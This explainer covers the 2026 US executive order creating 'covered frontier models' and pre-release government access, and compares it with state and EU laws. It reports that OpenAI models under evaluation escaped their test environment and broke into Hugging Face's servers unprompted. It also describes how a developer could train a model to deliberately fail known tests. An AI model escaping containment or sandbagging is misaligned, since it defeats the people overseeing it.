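# Covered frontier models and government access to AI models before release

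## What is a covered frontier model, and where did the idea come from?

In United States federal policy, a covered frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose skill at cyber operations, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, passes a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. President Donald Trump created the category on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The order invites companies that develop such models to let federal agencies examine them for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use them. The companies may decline, and the order imposes no duties on businesses that buy their models or build products with them.

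"Frontier model" on its own is a looser term for a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached so far. A model that counts as frontier this year may therefore not count next year. The order uses the term more broadly than "covered frontier model", since a model can be among the best in the world at mathematics or writing and still fall below the classified cyber threshold. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* conflates the two terms, explaining "frontier model" as a model whose cyber capabilities meet that threshold.

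Testing before release means that an outside body uses a model before its developer releases it to customers. Developers normally add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so testing the finished product may understate what the model could do if someone got around them. For this reason, developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing centre. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen.

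### What the order does

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials under him. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and cites the authority behind it, as Ballotpedia notes in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), its page on another of Trump's AI orders. A statute is an act of Congress that can impose duties on private companies and penalize those that ignore them. An executive order can sometimes bind companies too, but only if the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. The next president can also revoke the order by signing a new one.

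Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has two main parts. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen the government's own networks, mostly within 30 days, to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber-defence tools, and to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for dealing with their developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies as covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next. Section 3(c) provides that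 none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or preclearance. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

The government's access period lasts "up to" 30 days and is counted back from the day the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as access before public release, but that release comes later, so the government may have access well before the public does.

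The order also does not define its central term, "covered frontier model". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, listed the definition among the details that the order leaves open. Another was who would pay, since the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse.

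Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that hoped for early access to a covered model could not sue to get it. The section also preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and those powers can be considerable. By early July the administration had required Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to one of its models, which matters for judging how voluntary the arrangement is.

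Six bodies recur in any account of the order:

| Body | What it is | Its part in the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, which now also goes by "Department of War" | Its director decides on the covered designation, after consulting others |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian government networks | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies and helps design the framework |
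| Department of the Treasury | The federal finance ministry | Forms the clearinghouse and shares the lead on section 3 |
| National Cyber Director | The White House official for cyber policy | Advises on the designation, the framework and the clearinghouse |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce | Advises on the benchmarking process and the framework |
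| CAISI | NIST's centre for testing AI models | Tests models under agreements with developers; the order does not name it |

The last row is a little odd. The decision on which models are covered went to the NSA, an intelligence agency, even though CAISI had more experience than most of evaluating commercial models and the Commerce Department had made it industry's main government contact for testing. The choice is understandable, since the order concerns offensive and defensive hacking and the benchmarks are classified, but it left two centres of expertise in two departments.

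### The 2023 order and its compute rule

The US government had tried to single out the most powerful AI models once before. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which defined a category called the "dual-use foundation model". To fit the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), work across many contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and escaping human control through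 deception. The cyber example is close to the subject of the 2026 order. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

Unlike its successor, this order imposed requirements on companies. It invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for the national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them. Developers of these models had to report their training plans to the government, along with who owned the model weights (the file of parameters that is in effect the model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

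The definition was hard to apply because it depended on what a model could do or could be made to do. The order therefore set an interim rule until the Secretary of Commerce replaced it. It required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in a single data centre, had fast enough links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

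A compute rule lets a developer work out in advance whether a planned model will be covered, but computing power is only a stand-in for danger. The 2026 order is based directly on cyber capability, but a developer cannot calculate for itself whether a model is covered. The orders also differ in the kind of access involved, which describing both as "oversight" can obscure. Biden's order required companies to share information about their models, but not to hand over the models for testing. Under Trump's order, the government seeks access to the models themselves, but the order imposes no requirements.

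The reporting rule did not last, because Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Federal Register published a further order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that same month. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for removing onerous regulations, as part of the same record.

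The Trump administration kept the testing centre that the Biden administration had set up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift in the 2026 order, away from questions such as whether AI systems act on human values and towards threats such as cyberattacks. The centre continued to work with developers throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

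### From Mythos to the signed order

The White House returned to the subject because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no time to fix. A tool that finds many of them is useful to whoever runs it first, whether they want to patch the software or break into it. Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations and kept it from the public. OpenAI then launched its own cyber-capable system, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which made it harder to treat Mythos as an isolated case.

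Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders before everyone else, and the later order is similar, except that the government gets access first and helps choose who gets it next.

Personnel changes also mattered. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar", left that post in March. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then took leading roles in AI policy, according to *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Bessent's new role may help explain why the Treasury has such a large part in an order about hacking, though the text gives no reason.

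Over the following weeks, the administration's plans changed several times. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The version that leaked in the third week of May gave the government 90 days with a model before release. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that some of the companies in the talks wanted 14 days, while a group of Republican politicians pressed Trump to require government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems. A White House spokesperson dismissed the reports as speculation.

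Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He signed a revised text in private on 2 June. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the same day.

BGR compared the May draft with the signed order and found two notable differences, both in section 3. The signed order shortens the access window from 90 days to 30. It also routes consultation through the Secretary of Commerce, the NIST director's superior, instead of directly to the director as in the draft.

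Informed people disagree about how much the shorter window matters. Sacks called it a "game changer" because developers could fit a 30-day review alongside their other pre-launch work and lose no time. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) also quoted him as saying the framework should apply only to models that mark a "step-change" in cyber capability, and that the 30 days are calendar days. Neither point appears in the order. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger argument, since the signed document was otherwise much the same as the drafts.

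Cooksey seems to be right about the structure. The government still decides which models count and still has a say in who receives them early, and the cut from 90 days to 30 changes neither power. Sacks's point is about the burden of the review, and it holds only if the government can examine a model while the company makes its own preparations.

Anthropic and OpenAI each called the order an important step, and OpenAI went further than the order by asking for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

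The agencies' deadline for the framework was 1 August. That month, an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish it, and on 13 October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

### The change to "super intelligence"

Some of these bodies now appear under other names. Trump argued at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law permits. By the following day, NIST had renamed its topic page, which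 dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*.

CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Both names appear on guidance the agencies issued on 16 October, which the National Law Review summarised. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

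CAISSI's place in government may be changing along with its name. The administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

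The federal term "superintelligence" covers quite modest software as well as frontier models, although in ordinary technical usage the word means a system far beyond human ability. The September order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, borrows the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order changes the vocabulary but not the scope of federal law. Agencies don't have to rewrite older documents, so Executive Order 14409 still uses the term "artificial intelligence". The September order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition, which could change the law's scope if Congress adopts it.

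## How does a model become covered under the federal order?

The public rule for deciding which models are covered is two sentences in section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409. The tests of hacking ability are classified, and the threshold a model has to pass appears to be classified too. The framework explaining how developers can take part is not classified, but the White House has chosen not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from reporters who spoke to people at a briefing.

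In the sequence the order implies, a developer with a model in progress asks the government whether the model qualifies. Officials run the classified tests and compare the result with the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the government's access period can begin.

Officials need some access to a model to test it, but the access terms in section 3(b), including the confidentiality protections, apply only once the model is covered. The order also has no provisions for developers who never come forward. It does not direct the NSA to test their models, though the agency is free to do so once the models are on sale.

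### The wording of section 3(a)

Section 3(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, first directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The word "maintain" suggests that the agencies will revise the tests over time, which they would need to do because models improve quickly. The order does not require them to announce revisions, so the standard for coverage could change without most developers knowing.

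The tests are to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the order does not define. Finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it and carrying an intrusion through a whole network are different skills, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. The word "cyber" does mean that section 3(a) would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was no use for hacking, although President Biden's 2023 definition would have covered it.

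The agencies must then determine the threshold at which a model "should be designated" as covered. Read strictly, the order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process and does not forbid the agencies from publishing the threshold. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy, both treat the threshold as classified, and that is the natural reading of the order.

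The next sentence of section 3(a) gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. This could mean that the director sets the threshold, or that the director decides whether each model passes it. The grammar favours the first reading, because the threshold is the only thing the preceding sentence tells anyone to "determine". But the order has already given that job to three agencies together, and it would be odd to then give it to the head of one of them. Under the first reading, the order would also assign nobody to rule on individual models.

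Two law firms preferred the other interpretation. Wiley Rein told clients in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the agencies set the threshold and the director designates the models. Pillsbury likewise said that the director decides whether a model meets the threshold. The drafters probably meant this, although section 3(b) makes it slightly less clear by having developers go to "the Federal Government" for an answer, without mentioning the NSA.

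The distinction matters because setting a rule and applying it are separate powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA director has both, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. On the law firms' reading, the concern is weaker because the Treasury and CISA share in setting the threshold, but the NSA would still help write the tests that its own director applies.

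The federation would remedy this by bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision with federal agencies. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

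The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials "as appropriate", but does not need their agreement. At this step, the director may also consult the Treasury, which shares the lead on the rest of section 3, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but the order doesn't require it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

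The agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies. An assessment of a model also doesn't fully explain the rule. A developer might learn its model's score without learning how close the model came to the threshold or which tasks it failed. The list of recipients doesn't include customers or members of Congress.

### What officials told companies in August

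On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios. The next day officials went through the text with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

The text may not have been final. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the companies were reviewing a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the work had finished. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that some people in the industry complained of receiving little guidance, while others expected the framework to change with the technology. The official's statement may mean only that the agencies had produced a complete text by 1 August.

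Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. "Closed-source" means that the developer keeps the model weights to itself and sells access. The framework reportedly gives no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same thing, though the two outlets may have had the same source.

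If these accounts are right, the framework's definition does not match section 3(a). A "national security risk" could include biology as well as hacking, which would make the category broader, but the other two conditions make it narrower. The "state-of-the-art" condition also differs from a threshold because it depends on what other developers have built. Suppose one developer's model passes the cyber threshold this year and a rival's model reaches the same level next year, after the leading models have improved. A fixed threshold would cover both models, but a state-of-the-art condition might cover only the first, even though the second could do the same damage.

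It could be reasonable to treat the second model less strictly, since defenders would have had a year to fix the flaws the first one found. That depends on how fast hospitals and utilities patch their software, and it would be useful to know whether the agencies have assessed this.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to launch, according to Axios, but the order lets a developer ask about models "under development". A company that waits to ask until its model is nearly finished has less time to plan for the answer.

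No agency appears to have publicly named a covered model. Some companies have shared models with the government before release. OpenAI worked closely with officials ahead of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini notes. Both cases came before the White House announced that the framework was complete, and neither shows that the NSA's director formally designated a model.

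### Updates, open models and other gaps

Developers keep changing their models after release, and customers often fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The order, however, refers to "an AI model" as though it were one fixed thing. It does not say whether a fine-tuned copy of a covered model is also covered, who should ask about a copy that crosses the threshold when the original did not, or when an update is big enough to need a new test.

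De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that relatively inexpensive training at the end of a model's development can change what it can do. She wants any review process to detect such changes, which an agency would miss if it tested only the launch version.

The order has no procedure for removing a model from the category either. If the threshold stayed the same while the whole field improved, ordinary models would eventually pass it, and the category would no longer single out unusual ones. A state-of-the-art condition would prevent this, but it would exclude later models that are just as dangerous as those already covered. A model's status may also matter after release, because the help promised to hospitals and utilities in section 2 can include covered frontier models. A change in status could therefore affect whether a model belongs in those programmes.

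Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Section 3(a) makes no exception for them, but the framework reportedly does. According to Axios, the framework also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell reported that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later, and some developers who work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

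It is unclear whether the exclusion helps developers of open models. They avoid a review that might slow them down, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, according to Nolan. From a security standpoint, the exclusion is hard to defend on capability alone. Testing before release is at least as useful for an open model as for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw or restrict a closed model if someone finds a problem after launch but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

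Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The administration has considered other tools, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which can cut a foreign company off from American suppliers, and an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. This leaves open how the framework would treat a closed model from a developer in an allied country.

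The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation, and section 5 rules out a legal claim based on the order itself. A company that dislikes the result may be able to decline to take part, depending on how voluntary the arrangement is in practice, but even a willing participant might want to correct a mistaken test result.

### How a capability threshold might work

Nobody outside the process knows what the NSA's tests look like, but a public test from Britain shows the kind of choices involved. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

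If, for illustration, a model were covered when it succeeded in half of its runs, then on these results the May version of Mythos Preview would be covered but the April version would not. An agency that tested the model only in April would have the wrong answer for the updated version a month later.

The results are also less certain than they look because ten runs are a small sample. A model that would succeed half the time in the long run could easily succeed only three times in ten, or six. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of long-run success rates that fit the observed result.

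| Result | Success rate | 95% interval | Covered under the invented rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% | No |
| Newer checkpoint, May: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% | Yes |
| Imaginary larger test: 60 of 100 | 60% | 50 to 70% | Yes, but barely beyond doubt |

Both of the real intervals include 50%, so neither result shows with much confidence which side of the line the model is on. They do not even establish that the May version was better. If the two versions were equally good, with a true success rate near 50%, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. (There may of course be other evidence that the model improved.)

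The invented rule would therefore misclassify many models. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach five or more successes in ten runs about 37% of the time, and the government would wrongly treat it as covered. A model with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time and wrongly be treated as not covered. More runs would reduce both errors, but the last row of the table shows that even a hundred runs leave some doubt about a model fairly close to the threshold.

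Officials would also have to decide how to handle that uncertainty. A cautious agency might cover any model whose interval reaches above 50%, which would include both versions of Mythos. An agency more concerned about burdening developers might require the whole interval to lie above 50%, which would exclude both. The same data can thus produce three different outcomes, depending on a policy choice unrelated to the secret content of the tests.

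The result also depends on how the test is set up. Testers choose the model's tools, such as a program that scans a network for weak points, write its instructions, and decide how much computing it may use on each attempt. These choices can greatly affect the result of a long attack because one failure can end the run. If the 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of individual steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at 97.9% to finish half of them. A slightly better tool or clearer instructions could easily make that much difference, and under the invented rule it would turn an uncovered model into a covered one. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can sometimes recover from an error, but small changes in its success at individual steps can still greatly change how many runs it finishes.

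A larger computing budget can have the same effect. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and has enough computing to start again once after a failure, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 51%, just over the threshold, although the model itself is unchanged. With three attempts, the chance is about 66%. It is reasonable for testers to count repeated attempts because a real attacker can often try again too.

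A threshold such as "half of runs" means little unless the tools, prompts, budget, number of runs and whether the model's safeguards are switched off are also specified. A developer that tested its model with weaker tools than the NSA uses could mistakenly conclude that the model was not covered. Laws that rely on training compute or company revenue avoid this problem, but neither figure measures whether a model can hack.

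A capability test measures whether a model can carry out an attack when asked, but a separate test would be needed to measure whether it will do so unasked. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Protect Democracy argues in its lawsuit that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government checks for this kind of unprompted behavior.

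### The dispute over secrecy

Explaining why the White House had not published an unclassified framework, an official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unreleased on 10 September, and Conner noted in mid-October that it had yet to appear. On 3 December the White House announced dates by which six AI companies should have internal controls and outside auditors in place. Those commitments come from a separate voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and do not indicate which models the order covers.

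There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them. The usual reason to do this is to raise a benchmark score, but a company that wanted to avoid review could instead teach its model to fail the known tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. Detailed results are sensitive too, since a list of the attacks a model performs well would be useful to anyone planning an attack. And if the NSA has built tasks from its own methods, publishing them would reveal those methods.

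Several of the administration's critics accept much of this and mostly object to the rest of the program, not the tests. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, models her proposal on export control. For decades the US government has published the thresholds at which products such as encryption software and computer chips fall under its rules, while keeping some of its assessment methods classified. A company can look up the permitted key length or processor performance and tell whether its product is covered. For AI, De Mooy would keep the tests secret but publish a list of the capabilities that trigger a review, perhaps alongside a simple public screen based on computing or capability.

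The comparison is helpful but not exact. Engineers can read the length of an encryption key from a product's design and will agree on the answer. Hacking ability has no such unit, and a model's score depends on the test conditions, so a useful public threshold would have to include them. The government could publish most of these conditions, including the number of runs, the computing budget and the treatment of borderline results, without revealing the test tasks. A developer would then know which side of the threshold a model was on, unless the model was close to it.

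A public threshold might encourage developers to stop just short of it, which is a bigger problem if the threshold measures compute rather than capability. A company can train a dangerous model with slightly less computing than a compute threshold specifies. But a company that keeps its model's hacking ability below a capability threshold has done roughly what the government would want, and one that only pretends to has to make the model appear less capable on tests the company has never seen.

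De Mooy sets out five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the framework:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a determination is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

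On the first, she would have the government publish the categories of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the steps by which the NSA's director reaches a decision. She would judge the rules by whether a developer can predict before training ends that its model will face review. Developers can't do that at present, except perhaps by asking. On the fourth, she wants written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. On the fifth, she would let officials withhold technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The trend has been toward less disclosure. She says that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

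Five Democratic senators raised similar concerns in a letter dated 3 August, the same day as the White House's announcement (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked the administration for its public standards for judging whether a model is a security risk, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could submit technical evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal. They also asked how officials would make a distinction central to any threshold, between an isolated "jailbreak", in which a user's prompts get past a model's safeguards, a fixable weakness, and a capability that is unacceptable in itself.

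The senators warned that unpredictable decisions would drive customers towards Chinese models. Their main evidence was the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June, which it imposed under export-control powers, not the order. The suspension shows that customers have reason to fear sudden interruptions, but it is weaker evidence that a secret definition of "covered" would have the same effect.

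In September, a broader group called for publication in a letter to Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which drew support from both left and right, including Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. Rocco reports in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* that the organisers counted 28 organisations. The groups accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. They ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and point out that Congress is trying to write AI legislation without having seen them.

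The coalition also argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies gives those companies an advantage. Accounts differ somewhat on who has seen the framework. Forlini reports that various smaller companies attended the August meeting, while Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. Even if Forlini's account is right, a start-up that did not attend the meeting has no reliable way to find out whether its next model might qualify.

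The administration's defenders have cited national security and the evolving nature of the document as reasons for withholding the framework, according to Mitchell. National security is a persuasive reason to withhold the tests, but much less so for a procedure that officials themselves describe as unclassified. The claim that the document is still evolving is hard to reconcile with the announcement that the framework was complete. Whether it is complete may also matter legally, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, gives agencies more room to withhold drafts than final decisions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has filed a request for the framework, argues that it is a final decision and therefore clearly a public record.

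Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested records from four agencies on 7 August. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for them, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order faster disclosure. The group argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the review process could be out of date by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended.

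The group is seeking the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but its request explicitly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. If it wins completely in court, developers could learn whether the reported definition is accurate and how to ask for a decision, but they would not learn what score makes a model covered.

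## Which models do other laws single out?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) also single out the most powerful AI models. Unlike the federal order, these laws include public thresholds. All four rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The state laws also use a developer's revenue to determine its obligations. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold is covered, but the developer can dispute this. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add models below the threshold.

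| Law | Models it singles out | Does fine-tuning count towards compute? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Yes | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and others that the Commission designates | Yes, with a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model | 2 August 2025 |

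### The state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's usual rule for new statutes. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must learn from a broad data set, have general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks, so a system that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the law however much computing its developer used. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) notes that the 10^26 figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

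The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes afterwards. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on later training has used 1.1 × 10^26, which passes the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The law also covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, so a developer can be covered before the model is finished.

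New York's first version of the RAISE Act, from 2025, used different tests, but in March 2026 the state replaced them with definitions that match California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The companion bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the start date, limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. Illinois then became the third state to adopt the template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly independent audits.

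All three states have a second category, the "large frontier developer", for companies that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue doesn't affect whether a model is a frontier model. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large one must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

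A model's capabilities become relevant at this later stage. In its framework, the developer has to explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The developer sets those capability thresholds itself, and has to do so only if it has already passed the compute and revenue tests.

The states' definition of "deploy" also affects how their laws fit with the federal order. Under SB 53, deploying means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a federal agency for testing would probably not count as deployment. Giving it to a bank to find flaws in the bank's own software probably would count, and the developer would have to publish its report by then, even if general release were still weeks away.

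### The EU's presumption

The AI Act's equivalent category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can qualify. It can have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high impact capabilities when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure.

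The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields says a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model will pass the threshold. The developer can contest the result, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

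The category is partly relative. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission describes the models in it as among the most advanced "at that point in time", or equivalent in impact, and expects the list to change as the technology does. The reported federal framework has a similar "state-of-the-art" condition, but the EU has published its version along with the criteria for designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces those criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, evaluation results and the number of users.

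### Who answers for a modified model?

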